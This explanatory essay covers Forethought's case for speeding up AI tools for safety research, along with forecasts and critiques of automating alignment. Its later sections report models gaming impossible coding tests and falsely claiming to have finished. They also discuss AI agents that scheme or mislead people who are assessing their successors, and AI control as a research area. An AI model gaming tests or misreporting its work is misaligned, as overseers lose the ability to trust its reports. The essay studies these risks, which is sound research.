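# Forethought's case for using AI tools to speed up safety research ahead of AI capabilities

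## The forecast that makes timing matter

In March 2025, researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, argued that people can influence which uses of AI arrive first. They want people to bring forward the uses that make AI safer and those that help humans judge and decide well. The order matters so much to them because they forecast that AI may soon do a large part of the world's research. Progress that used to take decades would then take years, and a protective tool that arrived a few months late could be too late to help.

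Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024 (launch post, *Forethought: a new AI macrostrategy group*). Private donors fund it, according to its *About us* page, and it writes mainly for think tanks, AI companies and policymakers. Two of its texts make the argument. The forecast comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by MacAskill, a philosopher who previously taught at Oxford, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does much of the research that improves AI, so progress becomes far faster. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes the fullest case for speeding up particular tools.

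Both texts depend on a distinction between capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, for example by improving the training method or getting the same answers from a smaller model. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which is meant to make them pursue the goals their developers intended. Some work does both, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product.

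### How the growth argument runs

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "AI research effort" to mean all the research-relevant thinking that the world's running AI systems do. They measure it by the number of human researchers it would take to match that contribution.

Two trends drive the forecast. The first is that running a model of fixed ability gets about 10 times cheaper every year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens (chunks of text a little shorter than a word). By early 2025 a faster model with a better test score cost about four cents, a 500-fold fall. The second is that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends mean that each year the world can run about 25 times as many copies of a given model as the year before, while the supply of human researchers grows by at most 4%.

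While AI does only a tiny share of research, its rapid growth has little effect on the total. Suppose, for illustration, that AI contributes 1% as much as human researchers do. If its contribution grows 25-fold each year, it reaches 25% of the human total after one year and more than six times the human total after two. From then on, growth in total research depends almost entirely on growth in AI's contribution.

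The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies, and that research keeps a constant share of computing power. It leaves out the option of running smarter models, as well as improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would raise growth to 75-fold by the paper's estimates. There are also reasons to lower the estimate. Human researchers get better computers and software every year, which the 4% figure doesn't include. The trends also depend on one another, since investors would probably buy fewer chips if models stopped improving.

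### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse account for two kinds of diminishing returns to research effort. "Fishing out" means that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. Between 1930 and 2020, the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. "Stepping on toes" means that people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in effort over a year speeds up research only about 30-fold.

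Both effects enter a standard formula from growth economics. Technology grows at a rate proportional to S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4, where S is research effort and A is the current level of technology. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, the formula gives technological growth of 1.25% a year, which the authors take as the normal pace. A century of progress in a decade means ten times that pace for ten years. To reach the faster pace at once, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold, because of duplication. It then has to grow 40% a year, because ideas get harder to find. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by about 29, so the total increase is 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600-fold. Without the initial jump, effort has to roughly double every year.

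| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human researchers | 4% | about 1.5-fold |
| Total effort needed for a century in a decade | about 2-fold | 600-fold or more |
| AI research effort, conservative case | 5-fold | about ten million-fold |
| AI research effort, aggressive case | 25-fold | about a hundred trillion-fold |

The clock in the two AI cases starts at parity, the point where AI adds as much to research as a doubling of the human research workforce would. In the conservative case, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Efficiency still rises 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running models 2-fold, hence the 5. That would be enough for more than three hundred years of progress in ten. (A later passage in the paper gives "ten billion-fold" for this case, which does not fit the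 authors' own table; ten million is what 5-fold growth produces.)

### Slow experiments

Research also needs laboratories, pilot plants and patients, and a drug trial can't be rushed. The authors accept that this would slow things down. But they argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance quickly even if particle physics didn't advance at all. They also expect researchers to learn more from each experiment, because abundant AI thinking would make it worthwhile to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI researchers could also master many fields at once, or train for the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics that is five years old.

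A footnote estimates how much the need for physical work and equipment could slow progress. If thinking accounts for 70% of research input and physical work and equipment for 30%, and the physical part does not grow at all, the initial jump would have to be 3.7 times larger and the growth after it 43% faster. Together, these changes raise the requirement from about 600-fold to about 7,000-fold. Forethought rounds this up to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the increase in the conservative case.

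That calculation assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment, at a steady if poor rate. The economist Phil Trammell raised a more damaging possibility. A fast-growing population of AI researchers would first do the work that is easy to divide, and eventually extra researchers could do little except wait for experiments that must run in sequence. In Trammell's version, the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of effort, so a ten million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that on this model the case "no longer seems clear", though they still judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. This looks like the weakest part of the forecast. The enormous margin in the table comes from extending a curve far beyond the size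 of any past research workforce, and a different curve that fits the past about as well could remove nearly all of that margin.

### The software feedback loop

The conservative case does not assume a software feedback loop, the idea people most often associate with an intelligence explosion. In such a loop, AI improves AI software, and the better AI then improves the software further, without any more hardware. Moorhouse told a reader on the forum LessWrong that technology would speed up even if AI got no smarter than humans, because the amount of AI research effort would still grow much faster than human research effort.

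AI that helps improve itself can create a loop of accelerating progress, but the loop continues only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance, over many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier as an example of self-improvement without such a loop. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved Xerox's engineers some time and presumably helped them build the next copier, but the effect faded almost at once. Studies of past software suggested that research effort had generally produced large enough gains to meet the condition, and on that basis MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the loop roughly even odds.

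The main reason for doubt is computing power, which AI researchers need to test their ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an estimate in which this bottleneck cuts the returns about threefold, to below the level that a self-sustaining loop requires. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who looked at the computing power that experiments need and the months it takes to train a new model, and found possible ways around both. The question is still unsettled, but the conservative case holds even if the loop fails, and people have much less time to prepare if it works.

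### How close parity looked in 2025

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match human researchers within two decades, and possibly within one. They pointed out that the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts on a set of hard science questions, and matched experts on machine-learning engineering problems with time limits of up to about four hours. The length of the machine-learning tasks that AI could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in three to six years. They added that such tests use tidy, self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas real researchers have to choose what to work on and may wait days for a result.

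AI has since achieved much more in research, so these figures reflect what people knew in early 2025 and understate what models can do now. The caveat about tidy tasks is less dated, because a real experiment still takes time, no matter how capable the model that designs it is.

### Why not leave the rest to a later AI?

Someone could accept the whole forecast and still see little to do except alignment research. They might argue that a misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would take over, so no other preparation would matter, while an aligned one could solve people's other problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this reasoning is sometimes right. They see little sense in searching harder for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology for later too.

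But some challenges will arrive before the AI that could handle them. A small group could use AI of middling ability to seize a country or a company, and the superintelligence that came afterwards would belong to that group. Forethought expects this danger to arrive earlier than a takeover by AI alone, because a takeover is easier when powerful people are helping.

Some opportunities to act also end early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and treaties take years to negotiate even with very clever advisers. Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share.

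Work done now can change when AI help arrives and who gets to use it. Better data on a problem could let developers train a useful system sooner. A civil servant can't get advice from the best models if procurement rules forbid them. Forethought thinks that getting this help even a few months sooner could be "enormously useful", because so much would happen in those months.

Some readers think that this still spreads attention too thin. One objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that takeover by AI is the default outcome and outweighs every other challenge in the paper. Moorhouse agreed that anyone who believes this should concentrate on preventing takeover, but disputed how much this belief lowers the value of other work. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should think work on takeover 60 times as important as someone who puts it at 1% does. They should still value the other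 work at about 0.4 times the second person's figure, because it matters in the 40% of cases where humans keep control. This disagreement matters less for AI tools than for the rest of the paper, because automated safety research would be near the top of either person's list, and it too is worth more if it comes early.

### The argument from order

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude from the forecast that bringing an important use of AI forward by even a few months could matter. When AI is improving quickly, its abilities can change a lot in that time, so small boosts "could flip the ordering of key capabilities". They doubt that anyone could gain decades, since companies will build most valuable things soon after they become possible. The gain is largest where a particular protection counters a particular danger, as screening DNA orders protects against newly designed viruses.

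In an invented example, AI that can help an amateur design a dangerous virus appears on 1 September, but the screening tool that would catch the order for the virus's DNA isn't due until 1 November. A team collects the right data and prepares the laboratories to use the tool, which brings it forward three months to 1 August, a month before the danger. At 25-fold yearly growth, AI research effort multiplies by about 2.2 in three months (the fourth root of 25), and even in the conservative case it grows by half. Human research effort, growing at 4% a year, increases by about 1% over the same period.

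The example works because the gap was small. If the tool had been due five months after the danger, the same effort would have left it two months late, shortening the exposure but not preventing it. The example also assumes that the danger's arrival date doesn't change. If the team's work had happened to bring the virus-designing AI forward too, from September to 1 July, the tool would again have come a month too late.

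## How chosen uses of AI could be brought forward

In the DNA-screening example, the team gained three months by collecting data and preparing laboratories, without changing the underlying AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want people to do the same for many uses of AI that could lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers. They call this differential application development. It is one part of differential AI development, which means making protective AI technologies arrive before dangerous ones. The other parts are slowing risky uses and favouring types of AI that are easier to keep safe.

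Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the useful tools into three groups. Epistemic tools, such as an AI forecaster, help people find out what is true and predict events. Coordination tools help groups reach and keep agreements. For example, an automated negotiator might help two AI companies that would both rather slow down than race. The third group contains tools aimed at a particular risk, including systems that watch for new pathogens and automated safety research. On Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob told Moorhouse that this was "sort of a cop-out cluster", since it includes whatever people already working on a risk would like to automate. It may still include the most important tool, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that automating alignment research early could make an otherwise hopeless deadline possible to meet with enough computing power.

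An AI application depends on learning algorithms, computing power, data, the software and extra training that fit a model to a task, and people willing to use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt set the algorithms aside because a better one improves nearly every application at once. They treat the other four inputs as ways to bring a chosen application forward. For example, suppose a research group wants AI agents to do much of the work in interpretability, the strand of alignment research that looks inside a model to find out how it produces its answers.

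### Data and ways of grading

Models learn to do research from examples, but most of researchers' work never reaches a journal. A safety research group could save its working notes, meeting records and failed explanations for later training. It could also build a test by planting a known fault in each of several hundred models and counting how many of the faults an AI agent finds. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt value such tests because developers can use automatic scores to train a system, as DeepMind did by having its Go program AlphaGo play itself, and because developers treat published scores as targets.

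Notes about interpretability should improve a model's interpretability work more than most of its other skills, so good data can move one use ahead of the rest. But practice on one test can also make a model better at other tasks, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would pick tests where this happens least. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* also gives a reason to start early: people produce this kind of data at human speed, and more AI labour later may not speed it up.

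Data won't help much where nobody can say what a good result looks like. Researchers can check whether an agent has found a fault they planted, but they have no known answer to check against when a fault arises by itself in training, so an agent might become excellent at finding only the planted kind. Forethought worries most about conceptual research, because people are poor judges of whether a new idea clarifies a question or only feels satisfying. A model that learns from their approval could learn to persuade them rather than to clarify the question.

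### Scaffolding and further training

Scaffolding is software around a model, such as prompts, tools and memory, that makes it better at a task without retraining. The interpretability group could give one agent the tools to run experiments on a model and keep a log, and have a second agent look for flaws in each of the first one's explanations. The group could then train both agents further on its own data. Vaintrob recalled a 2023 estimate from the research institute Epoch that such improvements could help as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training.

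Specialised scaffolding improves AI's performance on one job without changing the general model. In research, though, software that lets an agent plan experiments, run them and learn from the log would be nearly as useful for making AI more capable as for making it safer. The next model may also make the scaffolding unnecessary. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that such work may be short-lived, but think it worthwhile if the boost comes at a critical time or produces data that stays useful afterwards.

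### Computing power and adoption

Once AI does most research, the pace of a field will depend heavily on how much computing power it gets, and changing priorities could become as easy as changing a budget. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want people to persuade company leaders and governments to back protective uses before then. The interpretability group would ask for a fixed share of a company's chips. This approach separates safety from capabilities better than the others do, because a chip running interpretability experiments can't run capabilities experiments at the same time.

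The people who control the chips, though, have strong commercial reasons to use them for something else. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this approach depended entirely on making powerful people care more about safety. One of the paper's authors replied that leaders also need to know in advance what automated research could do and when to spend heavily on it.

A better interface, stronger privacy or a trusted brand can get people to use a finished tool that would otherwise sit unused. This work doesn't change the model, so it should cause little spillover, meaning progress in capabilities that comes from work meant to speed up something else. Putting a tool to use can also require decisions that better engineering doesn't settle. The interpretability agents would need secure access to the company's newest models, and managers would have to decide beforehand what to do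 if an agent found a serious fault just before a launch. When Moorhouse asked what people might regret neglecting in ten years' time, Vaintrob picked the allocation of computing power and slow-moving institutions, because both take a long time to change.

### Tools for better judgement

The 2025 proposal gave each epistemic and coordination tool only a few lines. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) fills them out in five areas:

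- Collective epistemics: tools that show which claims and sources deserve trust.
- "Angels-on-the-shoulder": personal assistants that help someone decide well in the moment, for instance by warning them before they do something they may regret.
- Strategic awareness: forecasts, scenario planning and analysis of public information.
- Coordination tech: help with group decisions, negotiation and finding the right partners.
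- Assurance and privacy: ways to settle disputes, or to check that someone is keeping an agreement, without exposing their secrets.

Reliability tracking, from the first area, would show readers how often a pundit, politician or company has been right. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (Oly Sourbut, Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob, 2025) describes how it would work. An AI system samples specific claims from a database of one person's public statements, dates them, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It checks the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against later events, and the promises against what the person then did. The reader sees a rating for each type of claim in the browser, which might show that a chief executive is accurate about the industry but unreliable about launch dates. The browser also displays a warning if the record is bad, and the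 reader can open the individual judgements.

Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, which is cheap if thousands of readers share the result. Deciding what counts as true is harder. Forethought would score vague claims by averaging across their plausible meanings, and it suggests letting users choose which sources to trust on contested subjects. That choice could defeat the purpose of discouraging dishonesty, because a politician has much less reason to be accurate if readers who trust different sources see different ratings.

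People also have to believe the ratings. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that existing fact-checkers have had little influence mainly because few people use or trust them. A reader of Forethought's newsletter predicted that half the public would see even a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. Forethought also worries that people could come to rely on a mediocre tool that then recommends itself over better ones. Forethought doubts that building these tools sooner makes this more likely, since some tool will come first anyway. This reasoning holds only if the tool built sooner is at least as good as the one that would otherwise have come first.

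### What people have built and funded

Some tools of this kind already exist. On the social network X, bots now write some of the "community notes" that add context to misleading posts, and a note appears only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought also mentions early prototypes of reliability tracking. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered participants $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks on pilot tools for reasoning and coordination. Several of those projects have continued, some with funding from the foundation. The foundation also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the original proposal.

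A larger source of money has shrunk. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, planned in its *Request for Proposals* to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It closed applications in early February 2026, and on 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

### Markets and newer models

The forum commenter expected, roughly, that companies would build forecasting and negotiation tools without any help, because politicians, executives and academics would all pay for better predictions and firms would pay for help with mergers. The commenter would therefore concentrate on automating AI safety, governance and strategy work, where companies have less to gain and people worried about existential risk already hold much of the best training data. One of the authors replied that a market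 can eventually supply a tool but do so too late, and that the commenter's reasoning would also apply to automated safety research, since whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in it.

In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that markets could cancel much of the gain. If a donor pays for a tool, an investor who would have paid for it may fund something else. But this adjustment could take a year or two, and donors can choose tools that markets neglect. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect to gain only weeks or months for the most profitable uses, but think many months or even years are possible for neglected ones.

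MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users will prefer truthful models and that competition will favour those models. Coefficient Giving expects competition to remove obvious errors but leave subtle biases that don't hurt sales. Coefficient Giving's view seems more likely, because customers can't choose to avoid a bias they don't notice. Forethought believes that several useful tools could work well with today's models and that nobody has properly built them yet. This could be because the market isn't meeting demand for the tools, or because too few people want them.

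New models can also make a specialised tool pointless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Vaintrob compares some current work to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way. Forethought argues in its appendices that a temporary lead can still matter if it falls at the right moment, or if the early tool helps people build its successor. A better negotiating tool might be obsolete in a month, but governments could be negotiating a treaty during that month. Forethought therefore prefers projects that bring benefits soon, and datasets that many models can use over scaffolding for one model, though it still has to guess when a lead will matter.

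### Tools in the wrong hands

An automated negotiator would work just as well for people planning a coup. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more credible. They don't answer this objection in the appendices, but Forethought replied more fully later, in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. *Sketches* adds price-fixing, crime rings and collusion between AI companies to the dangers. Forethought thinks speeding up some versions of these tools would be good on balance, partly because they would also help everyone else organise against such groups, but it isn't yet confident which ones.

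Privacy shows why the choice is hard. A service that introduces people with shared aims needs to know what they really want. Governments and companies can use that information for surveillance if many people can see it, but if the service keeps everything secret, criminals can use it to find partners too. Forethought has no settled solution. Its *Design sketches* (2026) raises a similar worry about forecasting tools. If forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest users could outmanoeuvre everyone else.

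### Why speed up instead of slowing down

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give two main reasons in Forethought's appendices for speeding up useful tools rather than delaying other technologies. First, most people are happy to see a useful tool arrive sooner, whereas delaying a technology means fighting those who want it and often losing benefits such as medical research. Second, speeding up is easier because one team can do it alone, but if a campaigner talks one investor out of a risky project, another may step in.

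Vaintrob still sees a role for slowing things down, and warns that teams able to act alone should be careful. If many teams can each decide to release a tool, it will come out once the most optimistic team releases it, even if the others would have held it back. This matters most for coordination tools, where Forethought can't yet say which versions are safe to speed up.

The authors think that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on AI applications now, and that more than half could reasonably do so later. They argue that a person who improves these tools can direct a great deal of AI labour, and that many people can work in parallel without competing for the same few positions of influence, as they might in politics. Vaintrob later called the 30% "just a loose number" and guessed that it would mean at least five times as many people as were then doing such work.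 The forum commenter thought the share should be nearer 5%.

### Spillover

Speeding up chosen uses of AI could backfire if it also brings dangerous AI forward. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this risk is very small for something like a negotiation tool, which might attract investment to AI but might also draw talented people away from core AI research. Automating research is riskier, since a system that automates one field may help to automate another. They would weigh the benefit of having such a system sooner against the harm of giving the world less time to prepare.

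Suppose the interpretability agents arrive six months early and their scaffolding brings dangerous AI forward by one month. Interpretability researchers then have five more months to use the agents before dangerous AI arrives, while all other preparation has one month less. If dangerous AI also arrives six months early, interpretability researchers gain no extra time with the agents and all other preparation loses six months. Forethought doesn't estimate how much dangerous AI would be brought forward relative to the agents. Coefficient Giving judged that its own grants would probably do more good than harm, partly because the sums were modest, but that reason would be weaker if 30% of the field moved into this work.

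MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier might make it less abrupt, possibly because there would be fewer chips to run the first AI researchers on. If computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold a year, starting one year earlier would leave them with 40% as much. Some spillover could therefore be welcome, whereas Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt treat lost time as a drawback. The two views are compatible, because readers of the appendices are left to decide how bad an earlier start would be. But spillover can also make AI research more efficient, which would speed up the explosion once it has begun. Scaffolding for research agents would probably both bring the start forward and make the explosion faster, and an earlier start would leave less time for slow work such as treaties.

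## Whether AI will speed up capabilities research first

Even with a strong push to automate safety research early, AI may speed up capabilities research first. AI does best at work with clear scores and quick feedback, and capabilities research involves more of that work than safety research does. An engineer who changes a training method can run a benchmark to see whether the score rose. A researcher trying to make a model honest has no equally reliable score, because a model that had learned to hide its lies could pass many of the tests that an honest model would.

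Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that AI may automate AI research before most other work, partly because so much of it has clear measures of success. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show whether safety or capabilities research gained more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, found little data on whether safety teams gain as much as other teams, and asked companies to start collecting it. For now, predictions about whether AI will speed up capabilities research first have to rely mostly on judgement.

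### A forecast for ten research areas

Jan Wehner's January 2026 forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, is the most detailed attempt to predict whether AI will speed up capabilities research before safety research. It ranks five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research by how easily AI could make each one ten times faster.

Wehner rated every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means that AI can speed up the area more easily. The weights are in brackets:

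- Feedback (2.5): how easily researchers can tell success from failure.
- Computing power (2.5): areas that need more labour score high, and areas that mainly need more chips score low.
- Insight (1.5): routine engineering scores higher than work that needs new ideas.
- Task length (1.0): shorter tasks score higher.
- Economic incentive (0.5): how much AI companies want to automate the area.
- Scheming (0.4): how little harm an AI could do to the research by scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal of its own.
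- Data (0.2): how many papers and how much code an AI could learn from.

Wehner's judgement makes up five-eighths of each rating, and ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT make up the rest. An area's score is the weighted average of its seven ratings. For interpretability, feedback contributes 9.7 (a rating of 3.88 times a weight of 2.5) and computing power 19.7 (7.88 times 2.5). Insight adds 6.84, task length 7.62, economic incentive 1.94, scheming 0.8 and data 0.98. Dividing the total, about 47.6, by the sum of the weights, 8.6, gives a score of 5.53.

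| Research area | Type | Feedback | Computing power | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 |
| Training and running efficiency | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 |
| Training after the initial run | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
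| AI control (limiting the harm a scheming AI could do) | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Algorithms for the initial training run | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (AI help with checking AI's work) | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas have an average rating of 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Most of that gap depends on two factors, feedback and computing power. Feedback favours capabilities research, with an average rating of 7.5 against 3.4. Extra AI researchers don't help much in a field that is short of chips, so computing power favours safety research, 8.1 against 4.5.

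If the model leaves out feedback, the gap shrinks from 1.24 points to about 0.08. Raising the weight on computing power from 2.5 to about 5.4 closes the gap. If the model leaves out scheming, the gap is still about 0.94 points, so the forecast doesn't depend on AI sabotaging safety research.

It is uncertain how much weight to give computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but can already extrapolate from some very small ones. If experiments have to get larger as models do, safety research looks better in Wehner's ranking and a software feedback loop becomes less likely.

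All the ratings are judgements, and Wehner spent only about a week on the forecast. One reader pointed out that it assumes capabilities research needs relatively little taste or creativity. Wehner agreed that this was uncertain, and that the forecast would matter much less if the next big advance came from outside today's large language models. Forethought's argument is about differences of months, and nobody can convert a gap of 1.24 points into a length of time.

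### Slow feedback in capabilities research

Another reader of the forecast thought that capabilities research would lose some of its advantage as models improved. Once a model can do most tasks that take a month, developers have to give its successor month-long tasks to find out whether it is better, or find a quicker substitute. Many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. Safety researchers already use shorter tests because nobody could run the most direct one, which would be to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it did.

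AI may finish a month of human work in much less time, which would reduce the delay. But capabilities researchers face slow feedback today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave early evidence that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research on their own.

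The reader allowed two exceptions. Researchers who make models cheaper can hold ability constant and measure the cost, and those who work on initial training can measure how well a model predicts text. The first exception is important because efficiency comes second in Wehner's ranking and falling costs are one of the two trends behind Forethought's forecast. AI could therefore keep multiplying the number of AI systems doing research while other capabilities research slowed.

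### Feedback that is both direct and safe

In April 2026, Charlie Griffin wrote *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Griffin argues that delay is not the only problem with feedback in alignment research. The problem resembles drug testing, where giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but could kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not hold in people.

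AI companies can often find a tolerable compromise between direct feedback and risk. To train an AI to make money, a company could have it manage a pretend trading account, then a real one, and finally tell it to increase the value of a whole business by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback at greater risk, but even after the last one a reckless company could probably learn from the result and try again. It may be hard to tell whether an idea for improving AI is good, but benchmark scores eventually show whether it works. Griffin accepts that an AI trained this way might be dangerous, but argues that collecting the feedback usually isn't.

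The direct test of alignment would be to release a superintelligence, see whether it caused a catastrophe, and correct it if it did. Safer substitutes, such as human reviewers' approval, may measure something other than alignment.

Griffin thinks people's views on this depend partly on how much they expect to learn about superhuman models from experiments with today's, and partly on whether they expect AI to improve smoothly or in jumps. A reader replied that progress so far had been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Continuous progress would help, because each new model would resemble one researchers had already studied. But if researchers used each model to judge the next, they could carry an early mistake forward through many small steps.

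### How honest agents could mislead people

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, examine a plan of this kind in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. AI agents help humans study the next, slightly more capable agent and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers release the new agent and use it to help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming, but argue that the plan could still lead people to release a dangerous AI that they were confident was safe.

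The argument starts with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success, so experts may disagree about the result. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but others are hard, and people misjudge them in consistent ways. Alignment research has many of these hard tasks because nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers measure substitutes, such as a model's answers on an honesty test, and then have to judge what the results imply about a more capable model in real use.

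An agent that learns from flawed human judgements will repeat the flaws, and human reviewers will tend to miss them. Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity undermined it. In alignment, researchers might correct a shared mistake only after a misaligned AI was already in use.

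Humans make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. They can produce far more research than people have time to check, and may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

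Models from spring 2026 already misreported their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. People could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they won't know the right answer in advance when they ask an agent whether its successor is safe.

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming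 falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models acquire their character, and after reading them there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. In that case the chance of scheming goes back to 50%. The overall chance is therefore about 10% (20% of 50%, plus a tiny remainder), a hundred times the first estimate. Further papers that rely on the same theory would barely lower it.

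AI makes this problem worse because agents built from the same model share its training and blind spots. An agent could pick out a few key papers for humans to study closely, but the humans would have to trust its choice.

Developers could try to train agents for these judgements in two ways, and Bowkis and colleagues see unsolved problems in both. They could train an agent on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also learns to design better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn the wrong thing. Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check, for example by having two AIs debate it. Some of the smaller judgements would still be hard, and there is currently no good method for combining uncertain answers that depend on one another.

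Bowkis and colleagues show how the plan could fail, but they don't estimate how likely that is. Relying on human researchers would avoid some of these errors but might be too slow. Their argument still weakens the case for measuring progress by output. If AI helped a field publish ten times as many alignment papers, people might know little more about whether the next model was safe.

### Starting with research that people can check

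The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had suggested a way around part of this problem a year earlier, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to raise or lower a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. Some is empirical science, in which researchers run experiments and test their explanations against new data. The rest is conceptual work, such as deciding which dangers to plan for, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing.

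Capabilities research has plenty of metrics to improve, but much of alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which humans have a good record of judging. Empirical alignment experiments run at computer speed and often need less computing power than capabilities experiments. Carlsmith therefore wants AI to automate this empirical work first, then do a huge amount of it to find out how people can check conceptual alignment research.

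For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test which kinds of AI assistance enable physicists from other fields to reach the correct results. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help reviewers find them. They could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones before relying on it for problems whose answers nobody can check.

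These experiments would provide evidence about which checks work without anyone having to solve the conceptual problems first. The results would be difficult to apply, though, because planted mistakes may differ from real ones, as with planted faults in interpretability, and a method that works for string theory may fail for judging whether a new AI is safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) contains a similar warning that success on measurable alignment problems may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

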